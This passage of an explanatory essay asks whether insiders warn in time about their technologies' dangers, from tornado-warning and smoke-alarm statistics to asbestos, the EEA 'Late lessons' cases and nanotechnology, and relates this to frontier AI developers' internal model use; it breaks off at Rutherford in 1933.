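# Do experts warn in time about the dangers of their own technologies?

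## What counts as a timely alarm, and how its reliability is measured

The people who build a technology are usually the first to learn of its dangers, because they run the tests and know which ones they skipped. Societies tend to rely on them for early warning about products such as drugs, aircraft and solvents. How well that reliance works is an empirical question. It matters a good deal for artificial intelligence, because at first hardly anyone except its makers can examine a new model.

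A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. These companies use new models internally before the public can. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that developers may have strong commercial reasons to keep their best future systems internal permanently. While a model is used only internally, only the company's staff and the few evaluators it lets in can warn about the model.

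In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI developers, six of them anonymous, made this point in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies hold "substantial non-public information" about risks and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. The signatories wanted protection for people in their own position, so they had an interest in stressing how much depends on employees. But an official report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), also treats whistleblowers as a way of bringing systemic risks to light. Laws in California and New York have since begun to require reports on the risks of developers' internal use of their models, but they leave developers wide discretion over the contents. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (April 2026) still found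 that policymakers and the public lacked visibility into this use.

### The terms

An *insider expert* works on the technology, usually for the organisation that develops or sells it. A *neighbouring expert*, such as a university toxicologist who studies a company's solvent, works in a related field, or in the same field with no stake in the product, and can judge the hazard from outside.

An *alarm* is a statement that a technology may cause serious harm, made to people outside the developing organisation who could act on it. A memo to one's manager about a danger therefore does not count, and neither does an accident. Writers on AI risk often speak of "warning shots" and "warning signs", which AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) defines as events that raise concern. An alarm is instead something a person does, ideally before such an event.

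*Lead time* is the time from the first alarm to either the harm or the last point at which someone could have prevented it. The second end point is often more important. For example, once a developer lets the public download a model, nobody can recall the copies, even if the first serious misuse is a year away.

The *hit rate* is the share of real hazards about which someone raised an alarm in time to act. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases in which someone raised an alarm. For example, *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* (Ahrens, 2019) reports that, in American homes with smoke alarms, the alarms operated in 88% of reported fires large enough to set them off. That is close to a hit rate, though it also counts alarms that sounded too late to help. In a 2010 survey, 73% of the people whose alarm had gone off said cooking had set it off, and none said a fire had. That 73% is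 a share of soundings, whereas the false-alarm rate is a share of harmless occasions. A household that cooks 300 dinners a year and sets off the alarm during three of them has a false-alarm rate of 1%, even if every sounding that year was false.

Weather forecasters publish the false alarm *ratio*, the share of warnings that no event followed. For American tornado warnings in 2003 it was 0.76, or about three warnings in four, according to *False alarms and close calls* (whose abstract calls it a rate). The forecasters' false-alarm *rate*, the share of harmless storms that drew a warning, may still have been low, since most storms are harmless and draw no warning. Anyone who warns about rare dangers will tend to have a high false alarm ratio. How far an outsider should believe a given alarm depends on the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and how common real hazards are.

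Whether a warning came "in time" also depends on how lead time is measured. On 13 December 2022 a tornado in the Dallas–Fort Worth forecast region stayed on the ground for 16 minutes, and the warning went out seven minutes after it touched down. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, use it to compare two measures. Measured from touchdown, the lead time was zero. The weather service's official method divides the track into one-minute segments, gives each unwarned segment a zero and averages them all, which yields 2.65 minutes. Both figures describe something real, since people where the tornado began had no notice and people at the far end had about nine minutes. But the agency kept publishing the old definition beside the new numbers, which has made its average lead time since 2017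 look 12% better than it was. Western University's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment*, which covers Canada, counts a warning as a hit if it comes within ten minutes of the tornado's start. Similarly, when a product reaches its users gradually, an alarm too late for the first buyers may be early for everyone else.

Hit rates also mean little on their own, because a forecaster who always issued a warning would score 100%. After 2011 the American service missed more tornadoes while its false alarm ratio improved slightly. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they cite research that fits a simple explanation: after the tornadoes of that spring, forecasters tried to reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence. In doing so they would have raised their *warning threshold*, the probability of harm at which a warning becomes worthwhile. With the same instruments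 and skill, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

### Five steps from hazard to response

Warning people is a forecaster's job, but an insider expert has to step outside their job to do it, and several things have to go right. Bystanders in an emergency are in a similar position. In Bibb Latané and John Darley's model, which *Empowering bystanders* summarises, a bystander must notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, accept responsibility, choose a way to help and then do it. A bystander who fails at any step doesn't help. The last steps are different for an expert, who mostly has to persuade other people to act, while a bystander can pull someone out of the water.

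The table follows 100 real hazards along that path. The percentages are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Step | How it fails | Chance of success | Hazards left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the hazard | Nobody looks, or the sign is faint | 80% | 80 |
| Judging the evidence sufficient | Experts see the sign and put it down to noise | 70% | 56 |
| Speaking | Experts are convinced and keep quiet | 70% | 39 |
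| Getting the message outside the organisation | Managers hear it and it stops there | 75% | 29 |
| Being heeded | Outsiders hear it and carry on | not included | |

Although none of the four percentages looks alarming, their product is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.294, so the public hears of only about three hazards in ten. If outsiders acted on half of those alarms, about 15% of hazards would lead to action. Fixing any one step would still leave most hazards without a public alarm. For example, if a law made it perfectly safe to speak and all convinced experts did so, rather than 70%, the chance of a public alarm would rise from 0.29 to 0.42. To reach 0.9, each of the four steps would have to succeed about 97% of the time.

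Employing more experts makes an alarm more likely, since only one has to raise it, but it helps less when they share the same judgement. If five people each had an independent 0.294 chance of getting a warning through, at least one would succeed 82% of the time. But colleagues look at the same test results and talk each other into the same reading of them. Suppose the five share the first two steps, so they either all see a convincing hazard or all miss it, and differ only in whether they speak and get the message out. Then the chance is 55%, and hiring more colleagues cannot raise it above 56%. Experts in neighbouring fields are valuable largely because they might make different mistakes.

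Multiplying the percentages gives an exact result only if each one is measured among the cases that passed the earlier steps. Glaring hazards are easier to notice and probably easier to speak about, so multiplying averages from unrelated studies will not give an exact result. The delays at each step also add up. If each of the first four steps takes two weeks, the alarm arrives after eight weeks, which is too late for a model released after six.

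### Why the historical record cannot simply be counted

Several collections of past disasters are useful for seeing how warnings happen, but counting how often experts warned in those cases is a poor way to replace the invented percentages with real ones.

The first problem in measuring reliability is that people remember some cases and forget others. AI Impacts lists twelve warning signs from the history of technology, from Chernobyl to the Tuskegee syphilis study, and rates the harm as nil or too small to measure in only two of them, Three Mile Island and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. The list collects events that activists used to push for new policies, so it selects for public attention as well as for harm. That suits the list's purpose, but a hit rate computed from it would not measure how reliable alarms are.

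Such lists leave out warnings that prevented a disaster. Suppose experts raise a timely alarm about 30 of another 100 hazards, and authorities heed half of those alarms and prevent the harm. The other 85 hazards become disasters, and a historian who studies them finds a timely alarm in 15, or 18%. The true hit rate was 30%, and the historian's figure falls further below that as authorities heed more of the alarms.

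House fires show how prevented harm can go missing from official records. A survey in 2004–2005 found that American households dealt with 97% of their fires without the fire department, so the official statistics missed nearly all of them. In the 2010 survey that Ahrens reports, 5% of respondents said that the last time their smoke alarm sounded, it had alerted them to a real fire, while 22% said it had warned them of something that could have become one. NIST, the US standards agency, also says that people with smoke alarms may put out the less dangerous fires early. The recorded fires in homes with alarms would then be the worse ones, which would make the alarms look less useful than they are.

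Other biases make experts look better at warning than they are. Lawsuits and official inquiries bring private warnings to light, but they mostly follow harm. Investigators with legal powers often find a worried memo in the files of a company whose product killed people. Nobody searches the files of companies whose products turned out fine, though these may contain equally worried memos about parts that never failed. Hindsight adds to the bias because people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was, so a sentence that its first readers took for routine caution now looks like a plain prediction. To judge how reliable such memos are as warnings, one would need to count the similar ones that no harm followed.

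Worries that proved groundless are harder still to find. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* found only five relevant cases. In one, physicists on the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it would not, or almost certainly would not. The public learned of this many years later. It is on record because historians have studied that project in great detail, and a similar scare at an obscure laboratory might survive only as a page in a notebook. The false-alarm rate is therefore the hardest number to get from the historical record, because it requires a count of harmless cases.

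The biases pull in different directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Evidence that avoids the problem

A complete record of cases is the best remedy. The tornado figures are informative because Bewley and colleagues used every tornado reported between fiscal years 2008 and 2022, about 1,400 a year, and the warnings forecasters issued, including false alarms. Business fraud provides a closer comparison to insider warnings. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied all reported frauds in large American companies between 1996 and 2004, not just the famous ones. They found that detection depended more on employees, the media and industry regulators than on investors, auditors and the securities regulator.

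Even that register contains only the frauds that were detected. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), a later paper by the same researchers, estimates how many were missed. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, its former clients came under extra scrutiny whether or not they had done anything wrong. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that fraud came to light at six in every 100 of those clients and at two in every 100 other companies. If both groups cheated equally often, then normal detection catches at most a third of frauds, and fewer if the extra scrutiny also missed some. Dyck and colleagues' actual estimate was roughly a third. The method depends on an event that brings extra scrutiny to innocent and guilty companies alike, which researchers cannot arrange themselves.

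AI has the beginnings of a register in its incident-reporting rules. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody could soon be killed or badly hurt, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets limits of 2 to 15 days, as Delaney and colleagues note. These rules cover incidents, a narrower category than hazards that worried somebody. Developers also have to notice an incident before they can report it, so the register will contain little evidence of failures at the first step, noticing.

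In an experiment, a researcher can plant a hazard and count how many people notice it and how many of those speak up. Planting a harmless look-alike also lets the researcher measure the false-alarm rate. The weakness of these experiments is that the participants' jobs are not at stake.

In a survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, ECI (2023), a global median of 65% of employees said they had observed misconduct in the past year. Jaeger reports that 72% of those who observed it said they had reported it, which is close to the 70% that the table assumes for speaking. But this figure combines reports to the employer with reports to outsiders, and misconduct at work is broader and more familiar than a hazard in a new technology. The figure also depends on who answers. For example, telephone surveys found smoke alarms in 96–97% of American homes, while NIST puts the true figure below 92%.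 The surveys probably overcounted because homes without a telephone are also less likely to have an alarm. A survey of AI researchers would have the same problem if the people with the most to report had signed agreements not to talk.

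## Who warned first in the collected historical cases

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, edited by Harremoës, Gee and colleagues (2001), covers the histories of 14 hazards, including X-rays, asbestos, overfishing and mad cow disease. The agency, an EU body, added 20 more cases in a second volume (2013).

The editors of the first volume chose well-known hazards with enough evidence to judge how governments had handled them. They asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others did about it and when, what the resulting costs and benefits were, and what future decision-makers could learn. For the second volume, the agency took advice on topics from its scientific committee, an advisory board and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of environmental health researchers. According to slides from the Collaborative on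 Health and the Environment (2013), authors now had to date the first *plausible* warning and say where the knowledge came from. A plausible warning is easier to find than a credible scientific one, so the second volume's dates will tend to be earlier.

The table covers eight hazards from the two volumes. Lags are approximate where only a decade is available.

| Hazard | First warning | Who gave it | First effective action | Lag in years |
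|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays and radium | 1896 | Experimenters and doctors who used the rays (insiders) | 1921, British protection committee | 25 |
| Asbestos: lung scarring | 1898 | Factory inspector | 1931, British dust rules | 33 |
| Leaded petrol | 1925 | Public health experts (neighbouring) | 1970s, start of phase-out | about 50 |
| PCBs, used as insulating oils | 1937 | University researchers, from animal tests (neighbouring) | 1970s, controls by industry and governments | about 35 |
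| Mercury at Minamata, Japan | 1956 | Doctors, one of them employed by the polluter | 1968, factory stops the process | 12 |
| Asbestos: mesothelioma, a cancer | 1960 | Local doctor and pathologist | 1984, British licensing and lower limits | 24 |
| Antibiotics in animal feed | 1960s | British expert committee (neighbouring) | 1990s, follow-up of the committee's concerns | about 30 |
| CFCs | 1974 | University chemists (neighbouring) | 1977, US ban in aerosols | 3 |

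Half of these lags are about 30 years or more, and some of the entries barely qualify as "effective action". British inspectors brought only two prosecutions under the 1931 asbestos rules before 1969, and the lag is a century if measured to the asbestos ban instead. For CFCs, the lag would be 13 years if measured to the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* draws together the cases in the first volume. Its advice includes monitoring health and the environment over the long term, looking for blind spots, using lay people's knowledge, keeping regulators independent and acting on reasonable grounds for concern. It also distinguishes the ignorance of a whole society from "institutional ignorance", where somebody has the relevant information but the decision-makers don't. A warning can remedy only institutional ignorance, which the paper finds in most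 of the cases.

Even then, officials may decline to investigate further. British vets identified mad cow disease in 1986, but research into whether cows passed it to their calves began only in 1989, and experiments on whether cattle could catch the related sheep disease began only in 1996. Meanwhile, ministers cited the absence of evidence to reassure the public. In his preface to Harremoës and colleagues' volume, the agency's director, Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, concludes that a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more than a lack of trusted information.

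### Asbestos, from 1898 to the bans

Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, date the first warning to 1898, 19 years after Canadian miners began digging white asbestos in 1879. That year Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, listed asbestos work among four dusty trades with easily demonstrated dangers. A medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, glass-like particles. Deane saw that convincing proof would require comparative death statistics, because every unhealthy factory has a few old workers who seem to thrive. Women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910. These appeared in annual reports that circulated widely among politicians, and nobody refuted them, but they had little effect.

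The next piece of evidence came from an asbestos factory worker. In 1899 the 33-year-old told Montague Murray, a London hospital doctor, that he was the only survivor of the ten people who were in his workroom when he started. Murray described the case to a government inquiry on compensation in 1906, but added that he had heard factories were now taking more care over dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases, and nobody checked what had happened to the other nine workers. Also in 1906, a French factory inspector reported deaths among asbestos textile workers. Gee and Greenberg put the number at about 50, while *Hazards of unsettling the dust*, a 2001 book review in Times Higher Education, gives 16 in one factory's first five years.

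By 1918, American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. Britain's factory department had investigated the danger in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence for further action. One likely reason for the difference is that insurers lose money when they miss a hazard, so they act on less evidence.

In 1924 a doctor in Rochdale, home of the manufacturer Turner Brothers, concluded that asbestos had killed a worker named Nellie Kershaw, and said he saw 10 to 12 such cases a year. The government eventually ordered a proper survey, in which inspectors examined 363 workers. They found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those employed for 20 years or more and in none of those employed for less than four. These figures were probably too low, since the survey missed everyone who had already left because of ill health. Dust rules followed in 1931, but they covered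 only parts of manufacturing and not the builders and insulation workers who used the product.

Cancer was a separate hazard, and the record includes what the manufacturers' own staff knew about it. Doctors in several countries published cases of lung cancer in asbestos workers during the 1930s and 1940s, and Germany made it a compensable disease in 1943. By about 1949 the industry held two unpublished American reports of extra respiratory cancers in mice. Turner Brothers made three in-house investigations of cancer deaths around Rochdale and found no sign of a problem, but the company doctor, J. F. Knox, admitted that his knowledge of statistics was "nil". In 1952 Knox returned from the Canadian mines with assurances that many workers over 70 were still active and vigorous, an argument Deane had warned about 54 years earlier.

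In 1953 the company, which lacked the skill to find the hazard itself, asked an independent epidemiologist, Richard Doll, to study its workers. Doll found that those with 20 or more years of exposure had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. The directors tried to suppress the result, but Doll published it in 1955.

A South African doctor named Sleggs noticed several cases of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, near the asbestos mines and sent samples to a pathologist, Wagner. They traced the histories of 47 patients and reported in 1960 that all but two had been exposed to asbestos, some only by playing on waste dumps as children. In New York, Irving Selikoff asked a manufacturer for its records and was refused, so he used a trade union's. Of 392 insulation workers and other users with at least 20 years' exposure, 339 had asbestosis, and their lung cancer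 rate was seven times normal.

These cancers appear 20 to 40 years after exposure begins, which gave manufacturers a lasting defence. If a study in 1955 showed that dust levels in 1930 were deadly, a manufacturer could reply that it had since reduced the dust. Nobody could test whether the new level was safe until about 1980, and by then the manufacturer would have reduced it again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". In 1964, Knox and colleagues were already suggesting that the hazard at Rochdale might have disappeared completely.

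Britain tightened its rules in 1969, but they still did not take cancer into account. In 1982 a television documentary about Alice Jefferson, who had developed mesothelioma after working for a few months in an asbestos plant, prompted the government to introduce stricter limits and licensing. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993 and France in 1997, and Britain and the EU decided on bans in 1998–99. One Dutch estimate is that a ban in 1965 would have spared 34,000 of the Netherlands' expected 52,600 victims. Even the 1960 warning therefore came in plenty of time, and Deane's came much earlier.

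### False alarms and the choice of cases

Critics can fairly object that the European Environment Agency picked its cases to support the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act on serious threats before they have strong proof. The agency itself says the project illustrates how damaging it can be to neglect that principle. The 2001 editors conceded that every case was a hazard somebody had wrongly thought harmless, and that their contributors had strong views. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on CFCs, had discovered the ozone hole, and Morris Greenberg had helped set up the first register of asbestos mesotheliomas.

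The editors said in their defence that they had asked for objectivity and had looked for cases on the other side. They invited industry representatives to submit examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, and some recommended an American book with about 25. When the editors offered to print the strongest half-dozen, those who had recommended the book declined.

The second volume contains a fuller reply. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts from academia, industry and campaign groups, and collected 88 cases that someone had called over-regulation. A case had to pass two tests to count as a real false alarm. Regulators must have taken measures against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Only four cases passed.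 The other 84 break down as follows in their list:

- 28 real risks, such as acid rain
- 32 cases that were still undecided, such as mobile phones
- 11 alarms on which no regulator had acted
- 7 cases in which critics had looked at only one of several risks
- 6 trade-offs between one risk and another

The four false alarms led to a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American limits on irradiated food, extra corn planting in 1971 against a blight that did little damage, and the swine flu vaccinations of 1976. After twelve soldiers at a New Jersey army base caught a strain resembling the 1918 pandemic flu, and one died, leading experts voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million Americans were vaccinated before officials halted the programme over a rare nerve disease, which struck roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people and fewer than one in a million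 others. No pandemic came, but Hansen and Tickner think the decision may have been reasonable on the evidence of the time, since a pandemic could have killed millions.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticizes an earlier version of the study, by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007). Cox argues that they labelled many uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and that this could explain why they found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, and say they explained their method openly so that others could repeat it. But they remain confident that genuine false alarms are few.

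Cox has a point, but the tests also keep the number down. High confidence that something is harmless is rare. The World Health Organization's cancer agency, for example, had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic". The requirement that regulators acted also excludes the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which led many British parents to refuse the vaccine. If we count alarms rather than regulations, at least five of the 88 were false, and as many as 47 could be if every undecided case and every unregulated alarm turned out to be false.

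The review undercuts the claim that regulators have often acted against risks that later proved imaginary, because the critics who made that claim supplied most of the examples. It is much weaker evidence of how often experts raise false alarms. None of these numbers is a false-alarm rate, since the 88 cases leave out every harmless technology that never worried anyone.

### Clarke and Eddy's ignored experts

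Richard Clarke, the White House counter-terrorism adviser who warned about al-Qaeda before the attacks of 11 September 2001, wrote *Warnings* (2017) with R. P. Eddy. They start from disasters and look for an expert who predicted each one, whom they call a Cassandra after the prophetess of Greek myth whom nobody believed. In a talk reported by MIT News in *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke described a Cassandra as a recognised specialist who works from data, is willing to think about worst cases, and invites colleagues to prove the warning wrong. Ignored warnings include those from engineers who thought Japan's nuclear plants vulnerable to natural disasters before Fukushima, and from experts who expected New Orleans to flood before Hurricane Katrina.

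Clarke gave several reasons why decision-makers don't listen. They want to hear that other experts agree. They discount anything that hasn't happened in their memory, which Clarke calls "first occurrence syndrome". Several people may share responsibility, so none of them acts. Clarke said this happened at the credit agency Equifax, where a data scientist repeatedly warned that hackers could get in. The remedy may also conflict with their politics.

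Case studies are a good way to find such mechanisms, and they can show that somebody had the relevant knowledge in time. But they cannot show how often experts warn in time, because Clarke and Eddy chose disasters for which they could find a warning. The cases also cannot show that the marks of a Cassandra distinguish good warnings from bad ones, because that would require a comparison with experts who turned out to be wrong. For example, if ten out of ten vindicated experts had said "prove me wrong", but 90 out of 100 mistaken experts had said it too, hearing the phrase would barely help a listener tell the two groups apart.

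At the same talk, Clarke said that the sea could rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075. To reach even the lower figure by the later date, it would have to rise by about 12 centimetres a year from now on, more than twenty times the present rate. The second half of *Warnings* is a fairer test of the method because it covers predictions whose outcomes nobody knew in 2017, including warnings about pandemics and artificial intelligence.

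### How often insiders came first

Insiders clearly gave the first public warning in only one of the table's eight cases, that of X-rays. *Evangelists and Martyrs* (2020), a history of early radiation therapy, describes how people who worked with X-rays noticed that the rays burned them. They published reports within months. These workers had no employer's product to protect, and the harm appeared quickly on their own skin. Even so, Lambert finds in *Radiation* that excitement about the discovery drowned out concern for long-term health and that controls took several decades.

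Minamata is a mixed case. Hajime Hosokawa, who ran the factory hospital of the chemical company Chisso, reported the first patients to the health authorities in May 1956. Chisso's waste had poisoned them, but the disease was still unexplained when Hosokawa reported it. Chisso knew that it was discharging methylmercury, and according to the European Environment Agency it hindered research into the cause.

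The other six warnings came from a factory inspector, doctors, and scientists at universities or on a government committee. "One or two in eight" is not a general rate, since both volumes mostly collect cases that went badly. The sources also overrepresent outsiders, whose warnings appear in journals and official reports rather than in company files. Insiders may therefore have *known* first more often than the table suggests.

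Sometimes experts had the chance to warn and missed it. From the late 1960s, water suppliers in New England laid more than 700 miles of pipe with a plastic lining made using the solvent PCE. Doctors who had used PCE to treat hookworm had already published its side effects. The pipe manufacturer Johns-Manville, which was also the world's largest asbestos company, failed to recognise the danger, and nobody discovered that PCE was leaching into the water until 1976.

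The people who gave the six outside warnings could all get at the evidence without the manufacturer's help. They could examine patients, put dust under a microscope, feed a chemical to animals, or reason from published chemistry.

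## Which hazards developers are placed to see

All eight hazards in the table of early warnings harmed people's health or the environment, which helps explain why insiders were so rarely the first to warn of them. An asbestos manufacturer can easily check whether its cloth resists fire, but the cancers appear decades later in a hospital elsewhere. Insiders would probably account for more of the first warnings in a table of aircraft crashes or bridge collapses. Whether developers notice a hazard depends largely on where the evidence appears, and hazards can be divided into three kinds accordingly.

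*Device faults* are ways the product itself can fail. Its engineers usually see them first, because they run the tests. In 1970 McDonnell Douglas was pressurising the cabin of its new DC-10 airliner on the ground when a cargo door burst open and part of the cabin floor collapsed. Engineers at Convair, the subcontractor that built the doors, had described the danger in an analysis the year before. In 1974 a cargo door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and the crash killed all 346 people on board.

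*Distant harms* appear in bodies or ecosystems far from where a technology is developed, so doctors and other scientists tend to see them first. In the 1990s Indian ornithologists noticed that vultures were disappearing. In 2004 a team led by the veterinary scientist Lindsay Oaks traced vulture deaths in Pakistan to diclofenac, a painkiller that farmers gave to cattle and that the birds took in when they ate the carcasses. The drug worked as intended in cattle, so a manufacturer could have tested it on them for years and found nothing wrong.

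*Future capabilities* are dangerous things that nobody can do yet. There is no device to test and no patient to examine, so only people who take the capability seriously enough to think it through can see the danger. H. G. Wells described cities destroyed by atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, when no physicist knew how to build one.

### The certainty trough

Even with device faults, some people inside an organisation see much more than others. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how American engineers developed guidance systems for nuclear missiles, and how others came to believe the accuracy figures. Accuracy is usually measured as the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads would land. Nobody could measure this directly for a war, because the Air Force fired its test missiles from California to the Marshall Islands in the Pacific, whereas in a war missiles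 would have flown north over the Arctic. The official figures therefore relied on assumptions about how errors on one route would carry over to the other.

The engineers who produced the figures had doubts about them. The most certain people were those who were committed to the missiles and relied on the figures but had no part in producing them. Supporters of a rival weapon, the manned bomber, had the most doubts. Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate in 1964, made the missiles' supposed accuracy a campaign issue. General Curtis LeMay, an example from outside MacKenzie's evidence, had a similar attitude. *White vs. LeMay*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how he dismissed intercontinental missiles as "political and psychological weapons" and wanted the money spent on equipment for bombers.

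*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) plots uncertainty against distance from the work. Uncertainty is high among the makers, low among the committed users and highest among the opponents, so the committed users sit in a dip, the "certainty trough". The paper presents the curve as a schematic summary of several pieces of research. The curve has no units, so it can't show how much more an engineer doubts than a general does.

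The dip probably occurs because doubts get lost when a result is passed on. Suppose an engineer estimates that half the warheads would land within 200 metres of the target. The engineer knows which test flights the team excluded and which assumptions it had to make. A planner who receives the estimate sees only "200 metres", and has a war plan that depends on it. If this is common, the people who decide whether to use a technology will often be among the last to doubt it, since managers and customers mostly receive results rather than produce them.

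A reading group's blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), objects that the curve's horizontal axis mixes distance with politics. Goldwater's doubts about missiles had as much to do with his side in a dispute about weapons as with his distance from the guidance laboratories. This criticism of the opponents' end of the curve is fair, but it does less to weaken the contrast between makers and committed users, which matters more for noticing faults.

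Climate science provides a more serious challenge. For *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), Lahsen interviewed and observed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them, and found that modellers were sometimes less able than users to identify the shortcomings of their own models. Makers and users were also hard to tell apart, because several groups contribute to a large climate model. A scientist who wrote the part that simulates clouds may take the ocean part on trust from another group, and so be both a maker and a user of the same model. So although makers have the best access to a device's faults, users sometimes identify them better.

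Outsiders may also struggle to learn what doubts developers have. For *Wrong, but Useful* (2013), Christley, Mort and colleagues interviewed 24 scientists, officials and other users of disease models and compared documents about Britain's 2001 epidemic of foot-and-mouth, a livestock disease. One scientific paper reported that its model could in many cases predict exactly which farms would become infected. A government report completed the next year, which shared an author with the paper, described predictions for individual farms as too uncertain to be of much use. The government's chief scientific adviser, David King, told a parliamentary inquiry that the modelling had projected "what the outcome would be" under different control policies. Anyone who read only the paper or King's evidence would not have learned of the doubts in the report.

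### What nanotechnology researchers noticed

Nanotechnology makes materials and devices with features roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre across. In the early 2000s, some scientists began to worry that particles this small might harm people who inhaled them. If developers were always more doubtful of their own technologies than other people were, the scientists who developed these materials should have been especially worried.

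Maria Powell of the University of Wisconsin–Madison found the opposite in interviews at a large American research university. She compared scientists who were developing nanomaterials, mostly physicists and chemists, with scientists who might later study the health effects, such as toxicologists. Most of the developers thought the materials posed no new or substantial risks, while most of the health scientists feared they might and considered a wider range of uncertainties.

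The developers' confidence did not come from knowing more about the hazard. According to *The larger world of nano* (Mody, 2008), nearly all of them had learned what they knew about the toxicity of nanomaterials from mass media such as CNN and the New York Times, and only one had read peer-reviewed articles on it. Some were still adamant that the concerns had no scientific merit, though Mody judged that the data at the time were too ambiguous to settle the question.

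Powell's study was exploratory and covered a single university, so we can't infer from it what share of the whole field thought this way. But *Scientists versus regulators*, a later comparison of expert groups, also found that the scientists and engineers who developed nanomaterials perceived the least risk, and those responsible for assessing and regulating the risks perceived the most. The groups also differed in their attitudes to regulation and to technology in general, which helped to predict their judgements, so the regulators' greater worry doesn't prove that they had seen more evidence.

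These results fit MacKenzie's pattern better than they first appear to, if distance is measured from the relevant knowledge rather than from the product. A chemist who makes carbon nanotubes also measures their strength, and is likely to know the weak points in those measurements. On what nanotubes do to lungs, the same chemist relies on other people's findings and has a career committed to the technology, which is the position in which MacKenzie found the most certainty. The toxicologist knows how little the experiments on lungs have established.

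Expecting no hazard also makes people less likely to look for one. Mody describes a worldwide survey of 82 laboratories and companies that produced nanomaterials. When asked whether their materials carried any special risks, 35 said no, 25 described risks, and 12 did not know or lacked the information. Organisations that believed there were special risks were more likely to monitor the workplace and to have special procedures for waste. Those that saw no risk were therefore less likely to collect the measurements that could have changed their minds, though some may have handled safer materials and had good reason to monitor less.

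In a survey published the same year as Powell's study, scientists seem more worried. Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, telephoned 1,015 American adults and sent a postal survey to highly cited American nanotechnology researchers, of whom 363 replied. Both groups answered identically worded questions about what the technology might lead to. The table combines figures from Mody and Occupational Health & Safety's *Nanotechnology Survey* (2007).

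| Possible result of nanotechnology | Scientists who agreed | Public who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| New health problems | about 30% | 20% |
| More pollution | 20% | 15% |
| Loss of privacy | 30% | 44% |
| An arms race | 15% | 33% |
| Loss of American jobs | 6% | 38% |

The gap on health is well beyond what chance would produce in samples of this size, but the gap on pollution is only just beyond it. Scientists were less worried than the public about the other five risks in the survey, three of which are in the table.

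Scheufele and colleagues' findings are compatible with Powell's, because they compared scientists with the public, while Powell compared two groups of scientists. Even on health, about 70% of the scientists in Scheufele's survey did not agree that new problems might follow. The questions also differed, and someone can accept that a technology *may* cause health problems without being particularly worried. The two sets of fieldwork were nearly two years apart, and in that time the toxicity of nanomaterials became a bigger topic in science policy.

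That last explanation matters most for judging whether developers notice hazards themselves. Scheufele and colleagues link the scientists' concern partly to a debate among scientists and policymakers about the lack of research on nanotechnology's risks. Toxicologists had raised specific concerns, the Royal Society had called for more safety research, and an environmental group had lobbied the American government to regulate products containing silver nanoparticles. Most of the public had heard none of this. Scheufele and colleagues caution against treating the scientists' views as simply the result of such campaigns. Even so, many developers may have learned of the hazard from experts in neighbouring fields, which suggests that developers can take a distant harm seriously once others point it out.

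### Rutherford and Szilard in 1933

Experts can miss the danger of a future capability because they don't believe it is possible. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". He had a good reason to think so. Physicists could already split nuclei by firing protons at them, and each split released more energy than the proton had carried, but almost every proton missed, so the process used far more energy than it produced.

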